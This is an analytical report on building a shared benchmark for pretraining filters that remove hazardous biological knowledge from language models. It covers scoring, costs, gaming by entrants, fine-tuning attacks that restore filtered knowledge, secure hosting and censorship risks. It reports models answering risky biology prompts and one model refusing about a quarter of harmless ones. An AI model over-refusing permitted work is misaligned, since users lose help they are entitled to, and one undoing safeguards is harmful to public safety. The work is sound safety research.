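| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein models of 8M to 3B; 315 billion tokens | Four nested sets of viral proteins | Predictions about viral and non-viral proteins |
| Maini and colleagues | 1.7B model | Harmful web text, with rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags added | Success rate of attacks; standard benchmarks |
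| Glarou and Jaggi | Models of up to 1B trained on a filtered corpus | Medical text, with steps that suppress medical knowledge added | Fine-tuning needed to regain medical performance |

Most of these results are in units that don't convert into each other. For example, a 7,000-fold slowdown on medical text can't be expressed as points on WMDP-Bio, and neither can be expressed as an attack success rate.

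Only *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues) and Anthropic's study (Chen and colleagues) used WMDP questions. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, a keyword list, removed 46% of the above-chance score, and Anthropic's trained classifier removed 33%. The difference between the models could alone account for this gap, so it may not mean that keyword lists work better than classifiers. Without filtering, the models scored 52.8% and 33.7% respectively, so the first had far more knowledge to lose, and Rathi and Radford found that the same filter can have a larger effect on a more capable model. The keyword list also came partly from the papers behind the test questions and covered only biology. Chen and colleagues had to cover three other kinds of weapon as well, and chose a threshold that caused no significant loss elsewhere.

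Comparisons within a single study are much more reliable. Rathi and Radford can conclude that token filtering beat document filtering on medical text, and Chen and colleagues can conclude that their small classifier did better without Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To find out whether the keyword list is better than Anthropic's classifier, someone would have to run both on the same pool and train a copy of the same model on each filtered set.

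## How a shared benchmark could score hazard filters

As of December 2026, there appears to be no shared benchmark that compares hazard filters from different teams on the same data pool with the same training recipe. Stranisci and Hardmeier come closest in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, a benchmark study of harm-reduction filters, but they examine how the filters affect groups vulnerable to discrimination, not how much dangerous knowledge a trained model picks up.

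In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that published results are hard to compare because developers often don't say how much data they filtered or how much compute they used. Several studies found that filtering greatly reduced biological knowledge, but a filter applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that details of the implementation matter. Rathi and Radford also want better tests, since many existing ones need abilities that only large models have. For now, anyone designing a shared benchmark has to infer what would work from experiments that separate groups ran for other purposes.

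### Why one score is not enough

DCLM's quality filtering keeps about 1.4% of the documents in the pool. Two filters that strict could choose entirely different documents, and the resulting models may differ by several points in average score across many tasks. A hazard filter keeps nearly everything. If two hazard filters each remove 5% of a pool, at least 90% of the pool passes both, so the two models are trained on almost the same text and should have almost the same general ability. Any difference should appear only on the narrow subject the filters target.

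The benchmark should also use a different pool from DCLM's raw one, which is mostly text that no developer would train on, so a hazard filter's mistakes there would rarely matter. The organisers could apply one quality filter and give entrants the filtered text. O'Brien and colleagues took this approach by starting from DCLM's filtered text.

Each trained model then needs scores for both target knowledge and retained capability, since a filter could win on target knowledge alone by deleting all the data, or on retained capability alone by deleting none.

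The measure of retained capability has to cover both general ability and the harmless subjects closest to the hazard. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, so they compared their filters on those subjects. A broad average would hide such damage. If a model fell from 45% to 25% on high-school and college biology, its average over MMLU's 57 subjects would drop by only 0.7 points. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report those two subjects separately from the 53 with no biology. They leave virology and medical genetics out of both groups because these overlap with WMDP-Bio.

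### Turning two scores into a ranking

These three invented filters show how much the ranking depends on the rule for combining the scores:

| Filter | Target knowledge removed | General accuracy lost | Weighted sum, w = 20 | Weighted sum, w = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 points | 0 | 0 |
| A | 30% | 1 point | 10 | −15 |
| B | 80% | 2 points | 40 | −10 |
| C | 70% | 3 points | 10 | −65 |

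The weighted sum is

score = removed − w × lost

where w is the amount of target knowledge, in percentage points, that is worth one point of general accuracy. B wins if w is below 40, and using no filter wins if w is above 40. A never wins, because it beats B only when w is above 50, and by then having no filter is better still. Yet A is the best choice for a developer who refuses to give up more than one point.

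To handle that case, the organisers cap the loss of capability and rank the entries below the cap by how much target knowledge they remove. A wins with a cap of one point, and B wins with a cap of two or three points.

The organisers would have to word the cap carefully. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that caused "no significant drop" on their other tests, but a test with too few questions will rarely show a significant drop, even when capability has fallen. Maiwald and colleagues used a stricter standard, an equivalence test. Their data ruled out a change in loss of more than 0.02 in either direction, so they concluded that filtering had left their models' predictions of non-viral proteins essentially unchanged. A benchmark could likewise require that an entry's drop in capability, plus its margin of error, stay under the cap.

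The organisers could also publish the frontier, the set of entries that no other entry beats on both scores. B beats C on both, so C drops out and A and B stay. This avoids choosing a weight or a cap, but it doesn't produce a single winner, and a lucky run can put a mediocre filter on the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the paper on GRAM, argues that the competing goals of controlling a model's capabilities cannot be reduced to one metric.

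Most filters also have an adjustable threshold, so each one produces a curve of possible results. Chen and colleagues plotted such curves, as did Rathi and Radford. But each point on a curve takes another training run. As a compromise, the benchmark could rank entries at two or three fixed caps, let entrants choose a threshold for each cap, and publish the frontier alongside the rankings.

### Why small models may give no signal

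WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions with four options each. If a model has a probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a model scoring near 25%, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation only for gaps above roughly 3.4 points.

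Now suppose the unfiltered model scores 28%. A perfect filter would lower this to 25%, but the test could not reliably detect that 3-point drop, let alone rank two imperfect filters. Distinguishing a filter that removes 50% of the above-chance score from one that removes 70% would take about 41,000 questions, because their scores would differ by only 0.6 points.

The more the unfiltered model knows, the finer the distinctions the test can make. The last two rows of this table use the unfiltered scores of Chen and colleagues and of O'Brien and colleagues, assuming 1,273 questions in each case:

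| Unfiltered model's score | Points above chance | Smallest detectable difference in the share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 3 | more than 100 percentage points |
| 33.7% | 8.7 | about 40 |
| 52.8% | 27.8 | about 14 |

Comparing the two models question by question could shrink these margins, since both answer the same questions, but variation between training runs would widen them. Chen and colleagues report smaller errors, of 0.4 points on each score. If those errors are independent, their headline figure of 33% removed still has a 95% range of about 23% to 44%.

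Better questions would not fully solve the problem, because a small model has little target knowledge to lose. Roland and colleagues suspect that when a small model improves on a specialised subject, most of the improvement comes from learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. Larger models learn more about the subject itself, and a filter can prevent that.

Quality filters tend to lose their advantage as models grow, as in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, while hazard filters tend to gain one. A small experiment can therefore make a quality filter look better than it will be at scale and a hazard filter look worse.

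### What a large enough run would cost

O'Brien and colleagues trained their models until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. With 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, the usual formula gives

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

This is about twice the compute of DCLM's largest scale, which takes 7,300 H100 hours, so an entry would take about 14,500 hours at the same efficiency. O'Brien and colleagues' actual runs took slightly longer, partly because they recomputed some intermediate results to save memory.

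Each run would cost about $58,000 at the price of $4 per H100 hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Testing ten filters and an unfiltered baseline with three seeds each would take 33 runs, or about 480,000 H100 hours and $1.9 million. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000.

A better recipe might need considerably less compute. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 44.9% on MMLU. DCLM's models of the same size, trained with a learning rate more than six times as high, scored 42.2% after 138 billion tokens and 51.9% after 276 billion. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups used different testing software and MMLU is not WMDP-Bio. But if target knowledge follows the same pattern, a run of 3,700 to 7,300 hours could be enough.

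### Cheaper measurements

Organisers could keep the multiple-choice questions and record how much probability each model gives to the correct answer. This measure helped Magnusson and colleagues to predict the ranking of general datasets from very small models. Using it for hazard filters assumes that a filter that lowers the probability in a small model will also lower accuracy in a large one, which they did not test.

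The raw probability of a correct answer falls whenever a subject's vocabulary is unfamiliar, even if the model never knew which answer was right. Dividing it by the total probability of all the answers corrects for this. But Magnusson and colleagues found that the raw probability gave the better early signal on several tests, so the measure most likely to work in small models may also reflect actual knowledge least.

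A benchmark could measure a model's loss on held-out text about the target subject instead of asking it questions. Every token contributes to the loss, so it is far less noisy than a count of right answers. In the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues, the filter's damage showed up in the loss on viral proteins at all five model sizes, but in the mutation test only at the two largest.

Losses on different texts are hard to compare directly, so Roland and colleagues convert them into a compute ratio:

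compute ratio = (training steps after which the unfiltered model matches the filtered model's loss) / (training steps in the unfiltered model's full run)

A ratio of 0.6 on virology papers means the filtered model predicts them as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through training. A good filter has a low ratio on the target subject and a ratio near 1 everywhere else. Roland and colleagues used this measure on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

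Loss also appears sensitive enough to reveal filtering mistakes. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, so that the filter missed about half of the target documents, the average ratio on the target subjects was 0.85. Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. When the classifier was otherwise accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering noticeably less effective.

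This measure assumes that a model that predicts a text well knows its subject. Much of a virology paper is ordinary English in a standard academic format, so a filter that removed all scientific papers would raise the loss partly by making the format unfamiliar. Roland and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping papers on other subjects in every model's training data. Rathi and Radford removed tokens unrelated to medicine from their medical test text. Neither step shows how much a model with a given loss would help someone build a weapon, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that loss may be an incomplete measure.

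### Easier subjects and denser pools

A benchmark could use a stand-in domain, such as the medicine that Rathi and Radford filtered out. Organisers could then publish everything and choose a subject that small models learn well. Entrants would submit a general method for building filters rather than a finished filter, because a list of virus names, for example, would not remove medical text. The organisers would have to assume that the best method for the stand-in is also the best for the real hazard.

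That assumption is more plausible if the stand-in is about as rare as the hazard and as closely tied to useful knowledge. Medicine is much more common than a hazard such as biological threats. Rathi and Radford's document filter for medicine flagged 18% of documents, while the loosest filter O'Brien and colleagues tried for biological threats removed under 1% of the pretraining documents. Roland and colleagues used rarer subjects, including virology, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each with about 40 million tokens alongside 16 billion tokens of other text. Lisp is probably easy to separate from everything else. Casper and colleagues call hacking a harder case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Using several stand-ins would show whether a method works only on the easy ones.

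Another option is to keep the real subject but put more of it in the pool. Rathi and Radford chose FineWeb-Edu because even their 1.8-billion-parameter models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary FineWeb. But a denser pool can change which filter wins. Consider two invented filters and a pool of 550 billion tokens:

| | Filter P | Filter Q |
|---|---|---|
| Share of target text caught | 90% | 99% |
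| Share of harmless text removed | 0.5% | 5% |
| Target text left, if it makes up 10% of the pool | 5.5 billion tokens | 550 million tokens |
| Target text left, if it makes up 0.1% of the pool | 55 million tokens | 5.5 million tokens |

In the dense pool, P leaves billions of tokens of target text, so Q is clearly better. In the sparse pool, P might leave too little target text to teach the subject, and it removes only a tenth as much harmless text as Q. But the text it leaves might also be enough, since the models in the GRAM experiments learned something from 40 million tokens per subject. Tests on a dense pool can't show which is true, so organisers would need at least one test at a realistic density.

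### Sharing part of the training

Most of the cost comes from training every model from scratch, even though the filtered datasets are nearly identical. Entries cannot start from a shared model half-trained on unfiltered data, because filtering is much less effective when it starts late. Glarou and Jaggi cite related evidence that the effects of methods for shaping a model's behaviour generally survive later fine-tuning better when those methods start earlier.

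Organisers could instead run a very broad filter over the pool and train one shared model on everything it does not flag. Each entrant would then choose which flagged documents to readmit, and a copy of the shared model would continue training on those. Readmitting hazardous documents would raise the target score, and rejecting harmless biology would lower the retained score, so the design can measure both kinds of mistake.

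If the broad filter flags 10% of a 550-billion-token pool, the contested part is 55 billion tokens. Mixing it with an equal amount of ordinary text would make each entry's training run 110 billion tokens long. That takes about 2,900 H100 hours, a fifth of a full run. Entrants who readmit less would get more ordinary text to keep their runs the same length.

Roland and colleagues tested something similar. They trained a model without any of their four target subjects, then continued training separate copies on one subject each, mixed with ordinary text. The results were close to those of models trained on filtered data from the start. But the four subjects together had only 1% as much text as the core data, and the researchers warn that a larger share or repeated passes could make the results diverge. Documents may also influence a model more when they come near the end of training than when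 they are spread throughout. The design also gives a filter no credit for catching hazardous pages that the broad filter missed.

All these shortcuts need checking against full runs. The organisers could take perhaps five filters of clearly different strictness, train full-size models on the data each one keeps, and see whether each shortcut ranks the filters in the same order. Five filters give only ten pairs to compare, but that would give a first estimate of decision accuracy for hazard filters.

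### How entrants could game the score

The crudest way to game the score is to remove all biology from the training data. This lowers a separate score for harmless biology, unless the entrant keeps only the biology the retained-capability test covers. An entrant who knows the test consists of MMLU's high-school and college biology questions could keep textbooks and delete most research papers. Measuring the model's loss on a varied collection of biology papers would make that harder.

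Filtering for the test questions alone is more dangerous because the results would look excellent. WMDP-Bio is public, so an entrant could search the pool for the facts behind its 1,273 questions and remove only the documents that contain them. The target score might fall to chance while every other score stayed the same, yet the model would still have all the hazardous knowledge that the questions don't cover. A hazard benchmark therefore has to stop entrants from removing only the answers, whereas the usual concern with a quality benchmark is that entrants will add the answers to the training data. DCLM's contamination reports would not detect this kind of filtering, because they look for test material in the dataset and the entrant would have removed it.

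The best protection is a test that entrants have not seen, preferably on parts of the subject that the public questions leave out. Organisers should also look at scores on each topic, not only the average. In the largest protein model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the measured increase in loss on viral proteins. A hazard filter could likewise work well on one topic and miss another. WMDP-Bio covers six topics, so organisers could rank filters by their score on their worst topic. However, with about 210 questions per topic, each score would have a standard error of about 3 points, so only large differences between filters would be detectable.

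An entrant could also exploit the text that replaces what its filter removes. If a filter removes 8% of a 550-billion-token dataset, about 44 billion tokens of the training budget must be filled with other text. Exam-style questions or especially good web pages could raise the general score and hide the damage that the filter did. Even a well-meant replacement complicates the comparison, because it changes the data beyond what the filter removes. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, replaced the documents removed from their weak filter's annealing data with science that their classifier had approved. They did this to keep the amount of science similar, which is sensible for building a good model.

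The organisers can prevent this by accepting only a list of documents to remove. They would then run the entrant's filter on a reserve pool and replace the removed documents with a random sample of what passes. Entrants could not repeat documents, as they can in DataComp, or add their own text.

### Testing again after further training

A score measured right after training may not show how durable a filter's effect is, because anyone who has the model's weights can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that alters a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better at first on multiple-choice questions about the target knowledge. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text then quickly undid it, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Two filters with equal scores might also differ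 in how fast a model relearns the subject, so organisers could fine-tune every model on the same small sample and test it again. Roland and colleagues did this with 512 passages, about half a million tokens, for each target subject. Longer attacks are also feasible, as those in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors. Small models would again be a poor guide to how larger ones behave. In the protein experiments, restoring the lost performance on viral sequences took less than 0.04 × 10¹⁸ operations at the two smallest sizes and between 14 and 24 × 10¹⁸ at the largest.

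## Who could hold the documents, labels and tests of a hazard-filter benchmark

DataComp and DCLM depend on publishing nearly everything, from the pools and training code to many of the entrants' datasets. A hazard-filter benchmark could not safely publish as much.

### What full publication would release

If entrants published lists of the documents their filters removed, the list from a good filter would be an index of the most dangerous pages in a public crawl. Publishing the filter would have much the same effect, because anyone could run it on the pool and keep what it rejects. Most filters also score each page, so a reader could sort the pages by how hazardous they appear.

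The benchmark also needs an unfiltered baseline model that knows the hazardous subject well. EleutherAI offers the baseline from *Deep Ignorance* for download on its *deep ignorance unfiltered* page, as one of a set of 18 models. O'Brien and colleagues considered the release safe because their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. That argument would eventually stop applying if the benchmark moved to larger models.

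They were more careful with the documents their filter removed, which they withheld "in an abundance of caution". Withholding documents works only if outsiders cannot recover them by running a published filter on a published pool.

### What labels add to a public crawl

Releasing a labelled collection of hazardous pages can add risk even if the pages are already public. Privacy scholars argue that personal information anyone may read can still have "practical obscurity" if it is scattered and hard to find, and that collecting it in one place removes that protection. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* applies this argument to scraped datasets. Expert labels would also supply knowledge that people need to find such pages with a search engine, namely what to look for and how to tell a sound page from nonsense.

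A labelled list is also ready-made training data. O'Brien and colleagues think the main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge may be finding good text, because a few thousand extra steps of fine-tuning cost little. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, even though they are only a fairly harmless proxy. Publishing a benchmark's labels could therefore weaken the safeguard it is meant to measure.

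The index may add much less for someone who just wants a question answered. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) gave 398 risky biology prompts to 52 language models, and the most permissive model gave substantive answers to 95% of them. They did not check whether the answers were accurate or usable, so this does not show that the information is freely available in a dangerous form. But it does suggest that the strongest reason for secrecy is the labels' value as training data, which justifies withholding labels and filters for the real hazard but not keeping the whole crawl secret.

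### What auditors found in CommonPool

CommonPool is a useful precedent because its organisers screened it automatically for unsafe material and blurred faces before outsiders examined it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports an audit of the smallest pool, a random thousandth of the whole, downloaded in April 2025. The auditors extracted the text inside the images, ran software that flags personal data, and checked flagged items by hand because many were false alarms. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates.

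To count résumés, they searched for related words, discarded illegible and fake documents, and looked online for the people described in the rest. They counted a résumé only if it shared at least three details with a public profile or news report. To test the face blurring, they ran a second face detector on 100,000 images and looked at the ones where DataComp's detector had found no face.

In an earlier audit, *Who's in and who's out?*, an overlapping team (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) checked for sexual text. They sorted about 400,000 pairs by type of website and read the captions from sites that a commercial service rated as unsafe.

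| Material left after screening | Pairs sampled | Confirmed cases | Estimate for all 12.8 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés of people with a public online presence | 12.8 million | 168 | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with human faces that the detector missed | 100,000 | 854 | 100 to 119 million |
| Sexually explicit captions | about 400,000 | 211 | about 7 million |

These estimates are probably too low, because the auditors could count only what their tools detected. But most of the missed faces were small and may be hard to identify.

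The blurring also created a safety label that can be misused. CommonPool records the position of each detected face so that the download tool can blur it, but a user can turn off the blurring and use the positions to extract the faces.

Organisers also cannot easily take back a release. By the time of the 2025 audit, users had downloaded DataComp's datasets 2.2 million times. The organisers intended CommonPool for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. When an image link stops working, the caption and address remain in the published table. DCLM-Pool stores the text itself, so a page can stay in the pool after its author deletes it from the web.

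Filters can also remove things their designers did not mean to target. Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's CLIP-score filter, which keeps the best-matched 30% of image-caption pairs, and compared how often different groups of pairs passed. CommonPool has no demographic records, so they inferred groups from words in the captions, language detection and face-analysis software. English captions passed 48% of the time. Captions with words for LGBTQ+ identities passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Among about 11,000 images with a single detected face, those labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and 64% after.

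The software makes mistakes, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not prove identity itself caused the exclusions. Still, a hazard filter could easily have similar side effects, such as removing health advice about countries where a disease is common. Outsiders could find these problems in CommonPool because they could download it. If organisers keep a hazard benchmark's labels private, they will have to let independent auditors check for such problems.

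### Registration for access

The easiest way to restrict a dataset is to share it only with people who identify themselves. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does this for the WMDP-Bio forget corpus, a collection of 24,453 papers for testing methods that remove knowledge from models. Applicants give their affiliations, name every collaborator who may see the files, and agree not to pass the corpus on without permission. SecureBio tells them to get in touch if they have received nothing within 24 hours, which leaves little time for checks.

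O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from this corpus, so the arrangement has already supported serious research. It requires little beyond staff time and barely affects reproducibility, since any approved group can rerun an experiment. Closer vetting takes longer. Biohub warns on its *Request for Research Access* page that reviews of requests to work with restricted biological keywords or sequences can take up to 30 days. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report that committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months, and that applicants have almost no way to appeal.

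Registration cannot undo a leak. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding hidden marks to trace a leaked copy to its source, but marks that survive editing are still difficult to make. Registration therefore suits labels for a fairly harmless proxy better than labels for the most dangerous pages.

### An open stand-in and a private hazard

Organisers could publish everything for a harmless stand-in domain and test the real hazard in private. Both parts of this plan have precedents. Rathi and Radford described their medical filters openly. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic withheld key details of their tests on weapons text. No published study appears to have put the same filters through both kinds of test.

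The main cost is the second round of training. At the earlier estimate of $58,000 per run, testing five finalists and an unfiltered baseline once each on the real hazard would cost about $350,000. Anyone could reproduce the open half, but outsiders would have to trust the host's results for the private half. If the two rankings differed, outsiders could not investigate why.

### Sending the filter to the data

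A host could instead keep the pool and labels, run each entrant's code on them, and train the models itself. DCVLR's organisers did all the training for their competition, though only on small fine-tuning sets. Health researchers have kept data in place for longer. Approved researchers using OpenSAFELY in England or the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States send their code to secured patient records and can take out only results that pass a check.

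Bloomfield and colleagues propose similar environments for pathogen data, with isolated machines and no incoming internet connection. They would also bar researchers from taking away the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. A benchmark would need the same rule for its unfiltered baseline model and for any classifier trained on the private labels. Researchers could still query the baseline model without holding a copy. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a Center for AI Safety page, suggests giving approved users access to unrestricted models through a controlled interface.

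This arrangement is expensive, because the host must pay to run every filter as well as to train every model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 hours, which would cost roughly $11,500 at $4 an hour. Some filters would need far more. Reading a token takes a language model about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model judging every page in a 550-billion-token pool would need

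2 × 70 billion × 550 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10²² operations

That is more than three times the compute needed to train a model at the scale of *Deep Ignorance*. The host would have to limit how much compute a filter may use.

If the host trains every model, all entrants get the same treatment and nobody can submit the best of twenty runs. But most people improve a filter by reading the pages it wrongly kept or removed, and entrants could not do that here. They would have to develop the filter on substitute documents and submit it with only a partial idea of how it would perform on the real ones. Outsiders could not repeat the result, although the host could publish a record of every job, as some health-data environments do.

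### Secret tests and coarse scores

The tests need protection too, because an entrant who knows the questions can remove only the pages that answer them. DataComp prepared secret test sets, but BioTIER is closer to what a hazard benchmark needs. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts, and each prompt went through three rounds of review. A public tracker shows how often each model refuses the risky prompts and answers the harmless ones.

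Marshall and colleagues identify one theme only as "CA-1", because its name would be the detail most useful to an attacker. The theme accounted for 42 to 45% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it. A hazard benchmark could also report a filter's worst topic under a code, which would tell the entrant that a gap exists without publicly revealing the topic.

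Coarse scores also slow down entrants who try to learn a secret test by submitting repeatedly. An exact score on 1,273 questions has 1,274 possible values, so each submission can reveal up to log₂ 1,274 ≈ 10.3 bits about the test. If the host instead reports one of six bands, each five points wide, a submission reveals at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. The bands make the ranking little less useful, because a gap of three or four points between two filters on a test of that length could be due to chance.

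The expense comes from writing good questions and replacing any that leak. Readers cannot check secret questions for flaws, which makes the results less reproducible. Repeating the test would at least show whether the scores are stable. When Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, using the same prompts and grading, three models' refusal scores changed by 12 to 28 percentage points. Those models were live commercial services whose safeguards had apparently changed. A hazard-filter benchmark would test stored weights, which stay the same, so a similar shift would point to a fault in the testing.

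### Possible hosts

Government institutes have some of the necessary experience. Staff of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote *Deep Ignorance* and led its tests of whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge, using a British research computing cluster. This is good evidence that the institute can run matched experiments on a sensitive subject, but much weaker evidence that it would want to run a public contest, which involves setting deadlines and handling complaints from losing teams.

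Among nonprofits, SecureBio distributes a restricted corpus, works with expert question writers and publishes scores for dozens of models. EleutherAI has trained and released the most relevant set of filtered models. Neither example shows that a nonprofit could pay for central training every year, and EleutherAI developed its filters on GPUs donated by a cloud company.

Laboratories have the computers, and some already vet outside users. OpenAI requires organisations to describe themselves and their proposed uses on its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* page. But a laboratory that hosted the benchmark might be judging its own filters against its competitors', with tests that nobody else could see. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want a neutral body to oversee research, one that is neither hostile to scientists nor made up of their funders.

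The most plausible arrangement on this evidence is for a nonprofit to hold the documents and tests and train the models on publicly funded computers. Laboratories could contribute money and submit filters but should not score them.

### The censorship objection

A method that removes knowledge of weapons can also remove knowledge of a massacre or an opposition party. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. They consider pretraining filters the most demanding of these tools, because using one requires control of the whole training process. They also consider them the most thorough, because a model cannot repeat information it never saw unless someone supplies it later.

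Their evidence comes mainly from China. They cite press reports that Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. Other press reports they cite say that the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, has been building an approved training corpus. They also cite studies in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, apparently because state control had shaped the available text.

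A shared benchmark might make this problem worse. It would reward filters that remove a chosen subject completely while leaving the model otherwise capable, and a sophisticated censor would want the same kind of filter. The risk is especially high with the stand-in design, because it favours general methods that work on a new subject once someone supplies new examples.

A hazard-filter benchmark would help people build more precise censorship filters than crude keyword filters, which damage a model in ways that users may notice. Censors already have other options, which makes this concern weaker but doesn't remove it. They were filtering before any such benchmark existed, and DCLM has published a method for training a text classifier on any set of examples with little compute. Ball and Hackemann themselves note that governments can simply ban foreign models.

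O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise facts but not on general attitudes. This also offers little reassurance, because filtering could still keep a model from learning the date and death toll of a massacre, even if it might be hard to make the model loyal to a government that way.

A better reply is that the same experiments can expose censorship. Training matched models with and without a filter shows what the model lost because of the filter, and the retained-capability tests could cover history and politics as well as biology. Ball and Hackemann, who do not want alignment research to stop, call for standard tests of information suppression and for developers to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors.

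Keeping the list of hazardous pages private protects against misuse, but it also lets whoever controls the list add pages that are merely embarrassing. If the host is a government body, it seems essential to let outsiders read the list and report on its scope.

### Deciding what counts as hazardous

O'Brien and colleagues avoided this question by adopting WMDP-Bio as their target. The question would be harder to avoid in a shared benchmark, because the benchmark's definition would influence what many developers remove.

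BioTIER's experts sorted biology into three groups: a very narrow set of topics that they would exclude from training data and have models refuse to discuss with general users, dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to reach, and related biology that models should always answer questions about. Bloomfield and colleagues use five levels for biological data such as gene sequences and laboratory measurements. The lowest level covers most biological data and carries no restrictions, but the next already includes sequences from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Although the two schemes cover different material, they show that experts can draw the boundary in very different places.

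Developers' current policies give organisers no industry standard to adopt. Only 10 of the 398 risky prompts in the BioTIER tests were consistently refused by all 52 models, though some of the variation between models reflects weak safeguards rather than considered disagreement. The most cautious model refused 96% of the risky prompts but also about 24% of the harmless ones, mostly on borderline topics.

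Bloomfield and colleagues would give the decision to an independent board with experts in biology, AI, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would publish clear rules and decide by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to a neutral body. The proposal covers newly created pathogen data in the United States, not old web pages, but a benchmark could borrow most of the procedure. For instance, a website's author or an excluded researcher could challenge a label, and the host could publish how often its experts disagreed.

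Organisers could also report a separate score for each level of hazard, so that a developer who wants to remove only the narrowest set could choose a different filter from one who wants to remove all dual-use research. The labels would still need revision. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because doctors and researchers need it quickly. If a benchmark followed that rule, pages that filters were once supposed to remove would have to be relabelled as pages to keep. The host would then have to date each version of the labels and rescore old entries before comparing them with new ones.
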